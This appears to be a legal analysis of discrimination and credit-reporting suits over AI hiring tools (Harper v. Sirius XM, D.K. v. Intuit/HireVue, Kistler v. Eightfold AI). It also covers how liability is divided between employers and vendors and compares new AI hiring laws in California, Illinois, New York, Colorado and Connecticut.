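Compensatory and punitive damages require proof of intent under both Section 1981 and Title VII. If a plaintiff can prove it, Section 1981 is the more valuable claim, because Title VII caps these damages at $300,000 per person even against the largest employers. But Harper alleges that the model absorbed old biases, which suggests an unintended effect more than an intended one. Unless he can show that someone at Sirius XM wanted the result, he may face the objection that defeated Mobley's disparate treatment claims.

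Harper has an advantage over Mobley in proving disparate impact because he sent all his applications to one company. That company should have the records of the people he competed with and know which of the screening tool's features it had switched on. Harper still needs those records, because his own rejections, like Mobley's, are weak proof of a disparity.

Harper filed the case without a lawyer in federal court in Michigan on 4 August 2025, and lawyers joined him that autumn. On 6 January 2026 Sirius XM asked Judge Terrence Berg for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling on the written claims before any trial. Harper's lawyers responded in February. According to the docket on PacerMonitor, they attached three iCIMS documents, including one about how its platform can support compliance with New York City's bias audit law. The lawyers presumably want to show that the product scores applicants,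 since that law covers software that does. Both sides had finished their written arguments by 12 March, and Judge Berg had already decided not to hold a hearing. The case was still pending in August 2026, when Metz Lewis noted that the court had made no findings of fact.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman, had worked five tax seasons for Intuit, the company behind TurboTax, when her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion in spring 2024. She was already a lead on a team of about 400 tax associates and had earned a bonus every year. The ACLU and its partners filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. The complaint is a request for agency action and not yet a lawsuit.

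D.K. had to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform to be considered. A recorded interviewer asks the questions, and the applicant has a set time to prepare before filming each answer. The platform can also score the answers automatically. According to the ACLU, speech recognition software transcribes the recording, a second AI system interprets the transcript, and a machine learning model scores it against the skills the employer wants. An error in the transcript therefore affects both later steps. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems misrecognized, on average, half the words spoken by deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

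In D.K.'s first year at Intuit, software that checked whether staff followed their scripts had already misinterpreted her speech and marked her down. Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat. In 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that the HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

Before her interview, D.K. asked for CART, in which a trained person types live captions. Intuit told her that she could turn on subtitles in the HireVue software, but she found no such option when she started the interview. She used her Chrome browser's automatic captions instead, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. The assessment had about a dozen video questions and took her about three hours. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. The next month, she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers" and to "practice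 active listening".

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". If he is right, the argument about inaccurate transcripts and biased scores largely fails. The ACLU's evidence that software scored this interview is weak, because D.K. inferred it from the feedback email's return address and generic wording.

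D.K.'s claim about captions does not depend on whether AI scored her answers. An employer must provide a reasonable accommodation even if a person watches every recording, and D.K. says she could not be sure what the interviewer was asking. Intuit responded that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. The dispute is therefore over what Intuit offered and whether it worked, which an investigator can check without examining the AI model.

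Intuit has more than 18,000 employees, and the ACLU relied on its size alone to explain why the statutes cover it. The ACLU used the same three theories against HireVue that Mobley used against Workday, and added a claim under Colorado law that HireVue aided and abetted Intuit's discrimination.

Public Justice, one of the groups representing D.K., lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*. The EEOC's 2025 order to close charges based only on disparate impact should not have ended the whole charge, because the Title VII race claim rests on that theory but the accommodation claim does not. The Colorado agency can also apply state law.

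The order did end another charge that began in Colorado. A former Amazon driver alleged that delivery quotas effectively denied workers bathroom breaks and that this affected women more than men. The EEOC had been investigating for about two years when it closed the charge, according to The Employer Handbook's *When the EEOC Walks Away, Employees Can't Sue the EEOC Instead*. The driver then sued the agency instead of Amazon, and her suit failed.

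### Why the employer cannot make the vendor share the bill

An employer that loses one of these cases may want the vendor to pay some or all of the judgment, and the law offers two ways to shift the loss: contribution and indemnity. Contribution lets a party that has paid more than its fair share of a common liability recover the excess from others who are also liable. Indemnity moves the whole loss to another party, usually because a contract provides for it.

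In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable for pay discrimination had no right to contribution from the unions that negotiated the wages. Northwest had paid its female cabin attendants less than men for equal work under its union agreements. After the women won a judgment worth more than $20 million, the airline sued the unions for a share. The Court rejected the claim even though Justice Stevens's opinion assumed, for the sake of argument, that the women could also have recovered from the unions, that the unions bore significant responsibility, and that making Northwest pay everything was unfair.

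Northwest still lost. Neither Title VII nor the Equal Pay Act mentions contribution, and Stevens found no sign in their wording or history that Congress meant to allow it. Congress had also set out in detail who could enforce these laws and how, which suggested that it did not want judges to add another remedy. The Court also could not create one as federal common law, because the airline's liability came entirely from statutes.

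An employer that pays a Title VII judgment therefore cannot demand a share from its vendor under federal law, even if the vendor was also liable as its agent. The same rule should bar a vendor that pays from seeking contribution from the employers that chose its tool. State law may help an employer that loses under a state discrimination statute, since Justice Stevens counted 39 states that allowed some contribution between wrongdoers.

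### Whether an indemnity clause holds

The staffing firm Venturi had agreed to indemnify Blockbuster, the video rental chain, against "any loss arising from any employment claim" that treated Blockbuster as an employer. When the EEOC sued Blockbuster under Title VII, Blockbuster sought indemnification from Venturi. In a 2009 opinion available on Justia, the judge ruled for Venturi, reasoning that letting Blockbuster pass its entire responsibility to someone else would defeat Title VII's purpose.

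A federal judge in Alabama followed that reasoning on 9 March 2026 in refusing to let TCI of Alabama bring three staffing firms into an EEOC lawsuit to cover its liability. The EEOC accuses TCI of refusing to hire women as labourers at one of its plants and of telling staffing firms, including those three, not to refer them. Duane Morris' *Third Party Complaint Dismissed With Prejudice* (2026) reports that Judge Corey Maze ruled this way because a company should not be able to enlist others in breaking the law and have them pay if it "got caught". The firms may still be sued for following the instruction, according to The Employer Handbook's *You Can't Sue Your Staffing Agency*.

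The argument in *Blockbuster* does not depend on the employer being at fault, although an employer with a biased screening tool could fairly distinguish its position from TCI's. TCI allegedly gave the discriminatory order itself, while the buyer of a tool may not have known what the model was doing. In *EEOC v. M.G. Oil Company*, an ADA case, the employer called its own part "passive" and blamed the company that ran its drug tests. The EEOC and the testing company both relied on *Northwest Airlines* to argue that the employer could not pass on its liability, according to Justia's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. M.G. Oil Company*.

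Federal appeals courts have split over whether owners facing disability claims over their buildings can recover from the companies that designed them. In 2010, the Fourth Circuit held that federal law barred the owner of 71 apartment buildings from seeking indemnity from the architect for designs that allegedly shut out disabled people (Fitzpatrick 2010). One court that agreed with this line of cases said that owners could otherwise "ignore their nondelegable responsibilities under the ADA" (quoted in ConstructionRisk). In 2017, the Ninth Circuit let Los Angeles pursue state-law contract claims against the companies that had designed and built a bus facility (opinion on SCOTUSblog). That case concerned the ADA's rules for public services, not its rules for employers, but employers on the West Coast can still cite it.

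These rulings against indemnity aim to keep employers careful, which makes sense when the employer directs the conduct. When the employer buys a model, the vendor is usually better placed to find and fix a fault, so barring indemnity leaves the loss with the party less able to prevent it. The employer can still ask for validity evidence before buying, compare its own selection rates by group, and stop using the tool.

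It is hard to establish how much vendors promise, because their contracts with large customers are mostly private and the clauses in these rulings come from staffing, drug testing and construction contracts. Subscription software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, which would be small compared with a group judgment.

Suppose applicants whom a tool wrongly screened out sue only the employer, and a court orders it to pay them $1 million in back pay. The employer pays the tool's vendor $100,000 a year.

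| Contract | Employer bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity clause, or one the court will not enforce | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Enforceable clause, capped at one year's fees | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Enforceable clause, no cap | $0 | $1,000,000 |

With the $100,000 cap, a valid clause would reduce the employer's $1 million loss by only a tenth. The reduction may be smaller if the cap also covers legal costs. An employer that spent $300,000 on its defence would then recover $100,000 of a total of $1.3 million, or less than 8%. If contribution were available and a judge found the two companies equally at fault, the vendor would owe $500,000, five times the cap.

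The result reverses if the applicants sue only the vendor and establish that it was the employer's agent. The vendor then owes the full $1 million, which equals ten years of that customer's fees, and under *Northwest Airlines* it has no right to contribution from the employer. Its contract may require the customer to indemnify it, but that clause could fail for the same reason Blockbuster's did.

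### Choosing a defendant

Plaintiffs' choice of defendant can decide whether the vendor or the employer pays. A suit against one vendor can cover applicants to hundreds of employers and, if it succeeds, change the tool for all of those employers. This approach also works well for people who, like Mobley, applied to many companies.

An advocacy group may not need to identify an employer to seek an investigation. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the vendor Criteria, which sells Emotify, a test in which candidates match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU says this task closely resembles clinical tests for autism and argues that the test is probably an unlawful medical examination before a job offer. Because that argument depends on the test's content, an investigator could assess it without any employer's hiring records.

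Suing the employer is easier in most other respects. The employer holds the applicants' records, and a court can order it to hire the plaintiff, whereas the vendor has no such job to offer. The group of affected applicants is also easier to define, since they applied to the same company and were probably screened with the same settings. However, a victory changes only one company's hiring, and its competitors can keep using the same software.

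A plaintiff can name both the employer and the vendor, as D.K. did, and has reason to do so early. Title VII and the ADA give an applicant 180 days to file a charge, or 300 where a state agency also handles such complaints, and courts generally allow suits only against parties named in the charge. An applicant who names only the employer and learns a year later that the vendor set the screening cut-off may be too late to add the vendor.

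## Kistler v. Eightfold AI: suing a vendor under credit-reporting law

On 20 January 2026, two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for more than 100 employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law on credit reports and background checks, and California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). They argue that Eightfold compiles a report on each applicant, so applicants must have a chance to see and correct it. Under this theory, they would not have to show that Eightfold was an employer's agent or that its software disadvantaged any group. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests that no earlier suit had applied the FCRA to an AI tool.

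Congress intended the FCRA, passed in 1970, to cover jobs as well as loans. Its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described a company that had compiled files on 45 million people, largely by talking to their neighbours. Some files recorded people's drinking and marital troubles. Congress wanted people to be able to correct such files before they lost credit, insurance or work because of a mistake.

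### How Eightfold scores an applicant

Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues (2026), in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, take their account of the software mostly from Eightfold's own marketing, privacy policy and engineering posts. The software gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point, and lists applicants in order. It does this in three steps:

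1. A language model compares the résumé with the job description. It can recognise, for example, that a machine learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurer may have similar abilities.
2. The software calculates narrower measures, including the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, the chance that they would join such a company, and their resemblance to strong performers in the role.
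3. Another model combines these measures into a prediction of success. Eightfold trained it on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs whose outcomes it knew.

Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through a web address that included "eightfold.ai/careers". Bhaumik applied to Microsoft and received an automated rejection for one position two days later. Neither got an interview. They say nobody told them that a third party would score them, showed them a score, or asked their permission.

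### When a score is a consumer report

The FCRA applies only if Eightfold is a "consumer reporting agency" that furnishes "consumer reports". Only an agency can make a consumer report, and a company is an agency only if it gathers or evaluates information to furnish such reports. Together, the two definitions contain six elements.

| Element | What the plaintiffs allege | How open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
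| Communicates information about a person | Eightfold gives employers a score and rank for each applicant | Hardly |
| The information bears on "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" | Eightfold infers attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes | Somewhat |
| Someone uses it, or expects to, in deciding eligibility for a job | Employers usually review only highly ranked applicants | Hardly |
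| The company does this regularly, for a fee | Eightfold sells the service to over 100 customers | Hardly |
| The company assembles or evaluates information on consumers | Eightfold combines résumés with outside data and scores the result | Very |
| Its purpose is to furnish reports to third parties | Employers receive the scores | Very |

"Personal characteristics" is a broad phrase, though a skills match alone might not sound like information about someone's character. The complaint also quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, under which the company may draw inferences about an applicant's "predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs say the platform labels people "team player" or "introvert". Such labels resemble the files that worried Proxmire much more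 than a list of programming languages would.

### The duties that would follow

If the Match Score is a consumer report, the employer and Eightfold have different legal duties. The employer must tell the applicant in a standalone document that it may obtain a report, and must get the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting an applicant even partly because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights, so that they have time to dispute errors.

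Eightfold may supply a report only after the employer certifies that it has made the disclosure and obtained permission, will send the copy, and will not use the report to break equal opportunity laws. Eightfold must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", show people their files on request, and investigate disputes. The complaint's FCRA claim rests mainly on the missing certifications, which would have required employers to tell applicants about the scoring.

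On the plaintiffs' theory, PayPal and Microsoft broke the law too, although the plaintiffs sued only Eightfold. An employer that used the scores to turn away 900 of 1,000 applicants would have had to send each of the 900 a copy of their report before rejecting them.

The right to correct errors works best for facts. An applicant can show that a profile lists the wrong degree or confuses them with someone else of the same name. It is harder to prove that a score of 2.5 should have been 3.5, because the score is a prediction. Under the FCRA, an agency responding to a request for someone's file also need not disclose "risk scores or predictors", and Eightfold could argue that this covers the Match Score. The applicant's right to receive a copy of the report from the employer before a rejection has no such exception, so it may be more useful.

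### Software maker or reporting agency

Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March 2026, according to AI CERTs. It is now in the Northern District of California, where Judge Lin is hearing *Mobley*. In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it is not a reporting agency because it makes software that employers build into their own HR systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a July reply, it added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). No decision had been reported by 1 October, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still listed the credit-reporting theory as untested.

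Eightfold's best precedent is probably *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a Ninth Circuit decision that binds the court. Fannie Mae licensed lenders a program that assessed whether loans met its standards, and the program wrongly reported that a couple had been through a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because it only made the tool, and the lenders who used it were the ones evaluating borrowers. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* similarly argues that database companies do not become reporting agencies by storing their customers' data.

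The database comparison is weak because a database does not grade the people listed in it. *Zabriskie* is harder for the plaintiffs to answer because Fannie Mae's program did evaluate people. Their best reply is that lenders fed that program credit reports from the credit bureaus, whereas Eightfold allegedly supplies its own information. The Ninth Circuit also reasoned that Fannie Mae's purpose was to do business with the lenders itself. That reasoning does not help Eightfold, which has no stake in the hire beyond its fee.

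### Where the data comes from

Eightfold says it scores what applicants submit and what its customers authorise it to use. HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026) reports that Eightfold also says candidates can view the data and correct errors, and Fisher Phillips notes the company's statement that it does not scrape social media. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) considers a tool that works on the employer's own inputs closer to analytics software than to a reporting agency.

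The plaintiffs respond by citing Eightfold's marketing and privacy policy. The marketing describes analysing data from "public sources like career sites, job boards, and resume databases", with LinkedIn and GitHub among the examples, and the privacy policy mentions professional data from LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub. These statements can be consistent with Eightfold's denials, because a company can train a model on public profiles without looking up each new applicant, and can get profile data without scraping it. The complaint alleges that Eightfold gathered Kistler's and Bhaumik's social media, location and browsing data, but only "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs suspect this but do not yet have proof.

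The strength of the theory depends on what data Eightfold uses and how. If its software only compares an employer's résumés with the employer's job posting, *Zabriskie* probably protects it. If it trains its model on other people's careers, the plaintiffs can point out that it is still assembling information on consumers to produce reports, but that reading would make nearly every vendor with a trained model a reporting agency. The plaintiffs have a stronger case if Eightfold adds an applicant's GitHub page to the profile it scores. They would also have a good case if it carries data from someone's application to one company over to their application to another, as credit bureaus do with loan records. According to the complaint, Eightfold's privacy policy allows this reuse.

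A ruling about LinkedIn shows why data that applicants supply themselves may fall outside the FCRA. The plaintiffs in *Sweet v. LinkedIn* objected to a feature that helped employers find possible references among people who had worked at the same companies as a candidate. Judge Grewal's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015) rejected the claim, partly because the FCRA excludes reports that contain only information about "transactions or experiences" between a person and whoever makes the report (Mintz, 2015). LinkedIn's members had given it their work histories to publish. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) raises the possibility that Eightfold could use the same exclusion. The exclusion may not fit, though, because an applicant to PayPal sends a résumé to PayPal and may never have heard of Eightfold. It would also not cover a profile that includes information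 from other sources.

Eightfold's denial that it compiles outside data carries little weight on a motion to dismiss. The argument is stronger later, after the plaintiffs have seen how its system works.

The California claim may be easier to prove. According to the complaint, the ICRAA covers companies that collect, compile, transmit or communicate information about people's character and personal characteristics, as well as those that assemble or evaluate it. Eightfold would therefore gain less from arguing that only the employer "evaluates" applicants.

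### The withdrawn circular

The plaintiffs' broadest argument once had the support of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the FCRA. In an October 2024 circular, *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions*, the CFPB said that employers could not use outside companies' reports about workers without following the FCRA. It suggested that a company could qualify as a reporting agency if it collected consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or if it used public sources or data from its other customers to produce the scores. Morgan Lewis told clients in *CFPB Warns of FCRA Implications* (2024) that the CFPB's position applied to companies offering algorithmic scores as well as the employers who used them.

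The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, according to ClearStar's *CFPB Withdraws Several Guidance Documents for FCRA and Consumer Reporting Agencies*. FindLaw reports that the Trump administration rescinded the circular that month. A judge can still find the circular's reasoning persuasive, as with the EEOC's guidance. But the complaint cites the circular at length without mentioning the withdrawal, and all the job applications it gives dates for were submitted after the withdrawal.

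The timing matters mostly for damages. Set damages under the FCRA require a wilful violation, and in *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007) the Supreme Court held that this includes reckless violations but not a company's reasonable misreading of the law. The plaintiffs cite the circular as evidence that Eightfold knew its reading was wrong. Eightfold can reply that the agency had abandoned that view by the time Kistler applied to PayPal, and that *Zabriskie* made Eightfold's reading reasonable. Eightfold could therefore lose on what the FCRA covers and still owe only actual damages, which an applicant would struggle to prove without knowing whether the score led to their rejection.

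### What 10,000 applicants would be worth

For a wilful violation, each person can recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, and a court may add punitive damages. The totals below assume one award per person. The middle row uses the statutory damages that a jury awarded each class member in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a case about credit reports that wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists.

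| Award per applicant | 10,000 applicants | 1 million applicants |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (minimum) | $1 million | $100 million |
| $984 (the *TransUnion* jury) | $9.8 million | $984 million |
| $1,000 (maximum) | $10 million | $1 billion |

Eightfold advertises that it screens millions of candidates, so the figures in the right-hand column are plausible, though a court might reduce an award of that size.

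The complaint also mentions $10,000 per person under the ICRAA, but that minimum doesn't apply to class actions. The California statute sets damages at the greater of a person's actual loss or $10,000 "except in the case of class actions", a phrase the plaintiffs' lawyers omitted when they quoted the statute. People who sued individually could claim the $10,000, which would total $100 million for 10,000 Californians.

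In *TransUnion* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could recover for the inaccurate reports, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any business during the period at issue. Eightfold did send its scores to employers. But the harm in *TransUnion* came from a false and damaging label, and neither Kistler nor Bhaumik has identified an error in her profile. They also allege an invasion of privacy, which may be enough to show concrete harm. A federal judge who finds no concrete harm would usually return the case to state court. Littler reports that California's appeals courts disagree about whether FCRA plaintiffs there need to show such harm.

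### Secrecy and error, but not bias

A discrimination claim needs evidence about other applicants, which the *Mobley* plaintiffs have spent years trying to get. If the FCRA applies, Kistler and Bhaumik can prove a violation from Eightfold's contracts and the absence of employers' certifications, without measuring selection rates by race or age. Eightfold's published New York bias audits would not be a defence, because a vendor could break disclosure rules even if its tool produced equal results for every group.

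The absence of group statistics also makes a class easier to certify, but only under the plaintiffs' broadest theory. If scoring a résumé is enough to make Eightfold a reporting agency, every applicant has the same claim. If the plaintiffs must show that Eightfold added outside data, someone with a long GitHub history may have a claim while someone with no public profile does not, and the court would have to assess each applicant's claim separately.

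A victory would also do little to change how applicants are scored. An employer could disclose the score, get each applicant's signed permission, send those it rejects an accurate report, and keep using a model that ranks older people lower. An applicant who refused permission might not be considered.

The copies could still help in a discrimination suit. Members of the *Mobley* collective have yto show that Workday's AI features scored them. If employers had to send applicants their scores before rejecting them, each person would have that proof. Showing a pattern would still require the scores of applicants in other groups.

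## State laws that assign duties to vendors and employers

While the EEOC withdrew from disparate-impact enforcement, several states adopted new rules that apply to screening tools. Those in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have taken effect since October 2025, and Colorado's take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules differ most on whether a rejected applicant can hold the vendor responsible as well as the employer, a question that federal law has so far left to Judge Lin.

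A hypothetical case makes the five states' laws easier to compare. A Texas vendor supplies the same screening tool to one employer in each state. Each employer receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the tool advances 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.7, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Nobody intended the gap, but the vendor had tested the tool before release and knew the ratio.

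### Five laws and their dates

California regulates hiring software through rules that its Civil Rights Council wrote under FEHA, the state's job discrimination statute. The rules took effect on 1 October 2025 (Ward, *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*, 2025). Council members emphasised that they were adapting FEHA to software, not creating new law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025). The rules cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making" about one (California Civil Rights Council, *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, 2025). Spreadsheets fall outside the definition unless they make the decision, which is close to the line Judge Lin drew in *Mobley*.

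Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773 (*Public Act 103-0804*), in force since 1 January 2026. Under the amendment, an employer commits a civil rights violation if it uses artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect, uses zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, or fails to give notice that it is using AI for employment decisions.

New York's amendment, which does not mention software, writes disparate impact into the state's Human Rights Law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and it took effect immediately. Courts had already recognised disparate impact under the Human Rights Law, according to *New York State Human Rights Law Amended to Include Disparate Impact* (Dobre, Kaufman and Parkins, 2026).

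Colorado passed the most ambitious state law, SB 24-205, in 2024, but has since passed a narrower replacement. The 2024 act required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, including risk-management programmes and impact assessments. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court before it could take effect on 30 June 2026, and that on 27 April the court blocked its enforcement while the case continued. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It keeps the requirements for notices and record-keeping and the rights to correct data and to human review, and adds a section on who pays when a tool discriminates. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. As worded,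 the repeal also takes effect that day, so the 2024 act seems to have formally come into force in June while the court order blocked its enforcement.

Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's SB 5 on 27 May 2026. Since 1 October 2026, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing to its use of a screening tool. Duties to notify applicants begin on 1 October 2027.

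| | California | Illinois | Colorado | Connecticut | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Employers with five or more staff, and their agents | Employers with one or more staff in the state | Employers and vendors doing business in the state | Employers; vendors must supply information for notices | Employers |
| Is an effect without intent enough? | Yes, under existing law | Yes, by statute | Left to existing law | Left to existing law | Yes, by statute |
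| Is the vendor reached directly? | Yes, if it is an agent | Not by the new clause | Yes, by name | Mainly for aiding discrimination | Mainly for aiding discrimination |
| What does testing count for? | Evidence for or against | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Evidence a court may consider | Not mentioned |
| Who may act? | Applicants and the state agency | Applicants and the state agency | Applicants on discrimination; only the Attorney General on notices | Applicants on discrimination; only the Attorney General on notices | Applicants and the state agency |
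| Applies from | 1 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2026; notices a year later | 19 December 2025 |

### Whether the ratio is enough

A woman whom the tool rejected has the clearest path in New York. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025) sets out the same three steps as Title VII, with two differences that help her. At the last step, she does not have to show that the employer refused the less discriminatory alternative. If the vendor has a second version of its model that predicts performance equally well and advances more women, she can rely on it even if the employer had never heard of it. The amendment also covers a practice that "predictably" results in a disparate impact. The vendor's pre-release test is good evidence of that, though she would need to obtain it.

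The Illinois clause is shorter and leaves more questions open. It prohibits AI that has a discriminatory effect but doesn't mention business necessity, so a court will have to decide whether an employer can still justify a job-related tool. The clause refers to "subjecting employees to discrimination", and the Act's definition of "employee" includes applicants for apprenticeships but not for ordinary jobs. An employer might therefore argue, as Workday did about the ADEA, that a rejected applicant is not covered. The argument is weak here because the same sentence applies to "recruitment" and "hiring", and those words would have almost no effect if it protected only current employees.

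The other three states depend on their existing discrimination statutes. California courts allow disparate impact claims under FEHA, and the new regulations bar a tool that discriminates against "a class of applicants", subject to any available defence. Colorado and Connecticut courts generally look to Title VII cases when they interpret their own statutes, so the woman can probably sue over the effect there too. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the bill's original purpose included making certain uses of an automated hiring process an unlawful practice in themselves, but the enacted version only removes a defence.

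Judges in Colorado and Connecticut rely on federal cases, so they might follow the Supreme Court if it adopted the Justice Department's narrow reading of Title VII. New York's judges could not easily do so, because the state's own statute now sets out the burdens of proof.

### Reaching the vendor in Texas

California's regulations define an agent as a person acting on an employer's behalf to "exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", and list applicant screening among the examples. Such an agent "is also an 'employer'". A separate clause makes employers liable for what their agents do. In *Miller*, the Ninth Circuit read the word "agent" in Title VII as serving only to make the employer liable, but these provisions make that reading hard to apply to California's regulations.

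The definition does not mention control, an issue the California Supreme Court did not resolve in *Raines*. The vendor can still argue that nobody acts "on behalf of" a customer who has no say over how the work is done. It can also point out that the California Civil Rights Council's *Automated Decision System Regulations Proposed Text* (2024) expressly included third parties that provide services related to hiring decisions, while the final definition does not. The applicant can answer that the final version covers screening done "in whole or in part" through an automated system, which describes this tool. Bloomberg Law nonetheless reports that the regulations left it to the Legislature to decide how much liability AI developers should face. A company that only licenses a model to another vendor may therefore escape liability, while one that runs the screening for employers probably will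 not.

The new AI clause in the Illinois Human Rights Act applies only to "an employer". The ban on sexual harassment in the same section also names the "agent of any employer", so a vendor can argue that legislators deliberately left agents out of the AI clause. Draft rules from the Illinois Department of Human Rights would have applied to employers' agents, including recruiters, according to JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*, but the department withdrew the draft in June 2026. For now, a job applicant in Illinois has a much better claim against the employer than against the vendor.

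Connecticut's statute forbids discrimination "by the employer or the employer's agent", but the prohibition applies to the employer. The employer is therefore liable for its agent's discrimination, while it is unclear whether the agent can be sued. The clause against aiding discrimination is a better basis for a claim against the vendor. It covers "any person, whether an employer or an employee or not", and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) leaves it in place.

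New York has a similar clause. In *Griffin v. Sirva* (2017), workers at a New York moving firm lost their jobs over old convictions, allegedly because a national van line's contract penalised the firm for using them. New York's highest court held that an out-of-state company could be liable for aiding the discrimination even if it was not the workers' employer. The Texas vendor is in a somewhat better position than the van line because it never told anyone whom to reject. Aiding also usually implies some knowledge of what the other party is doing, which is hard to apply to a disparity that nobody intended. This vendor did know the ratio, however, which makes it harder to defend.

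### How Colorado divides the bill

Only Colorado names vendors as possible defendants. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) calls them "developers" and employers "deployers", and section 1707 provides that either "may be held liable" under the state's discrimination laws for a decision that a tool materially influenced. How much this adds to existing law is debatable. The act twice disclaims any new private right to sue, so a vendor can argue that section 1707 only describes existing liability and that Colorado's discrimination statute never covered software companies. But the section also divides fault between vendors and employers and limits the vendor's share, and those rules would have little purpose if vendors could not be defendants.

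The limits address vendors' common complaint that they cannot control how customers use the product. A vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Suppose the Texas vendor sold its scores as an aid to recruiters, but the Colorado employer automatically rejected everyone below a cut-off. The vendor is not liable under the section if nothing in its materials or settings supported that use. However, an advertisement promising automatic rejection would bring that use within the list even if the contract forbade it.

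An employer that loses a Title VII case has no right to contribution from its vendor, but in Colorado the court must allocate fault between them. If the women's claims were worth $1 million and the court found the vendor 70% at fault, the vendor would owe $700,000 and the employer $300,000. The act voids any indemnity clause that would pass one party's own share to the other, although both may insure against the loss. A vendor that met its disclosure duties can still enforce an indemnity against a customer that used the tool in an unapproved way.

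This is fairer between the two companies than it is to the applicants, because the act does not create joint liability, under which each defendant would owe the whole sum. If the vendor went bankrupt, the applicants would collect only $300,000 unless other Colorado law imposed joint liability.

### What the vendor's own test is worth

Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, none of the five states' laws requires anyone to test a screening tool for bias. California comes closest, because relevant evidence in court there includes anti-bias testing "or the lack of evidence" of it, along with the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the effort, its results, and the response to those results. Testing is not a safe harbour, since a judge in the invented case would learn that the vendor measured a ratio of 0.7 and released the tool anyway, which would probably hurt the vendor more than a poorly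 run test. The same rule would help the vendor if it had retrained the model after finding 0.7 and reached 0.9.

Connecticut copied most of California's list, but its statute provides only that a court or the state's human rights commission "may consider" the evidence, and it does not mention a failure to test. An employer can offer a good test as evidence, but the lack of one may not hurt its case.

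California's approach also puts pressure on vendors that keep their tests privileged, as Workday did, because they then have little evidence to offer on a factor that the regulations make relevant. Courts are usually reluctant to hold a party's claim of privilege against it, so these vendors may lose no more than a good argument.

Colorado's documentation duties could discourage testing. Vendors must tell employers about a tool's "known limitations", including known risks. The Texas vendor knows about the ratio of 0.7, so it would have to consider disclosing it, but a competitor that never measured the ratio has nothing to disclose. The impact assessments in the 2024 act would have reduced the advantage of not testing. The remaining deterrent is that a court dividing up the fault might treat deliberate ignorance as a separate fault.

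### Notices and records

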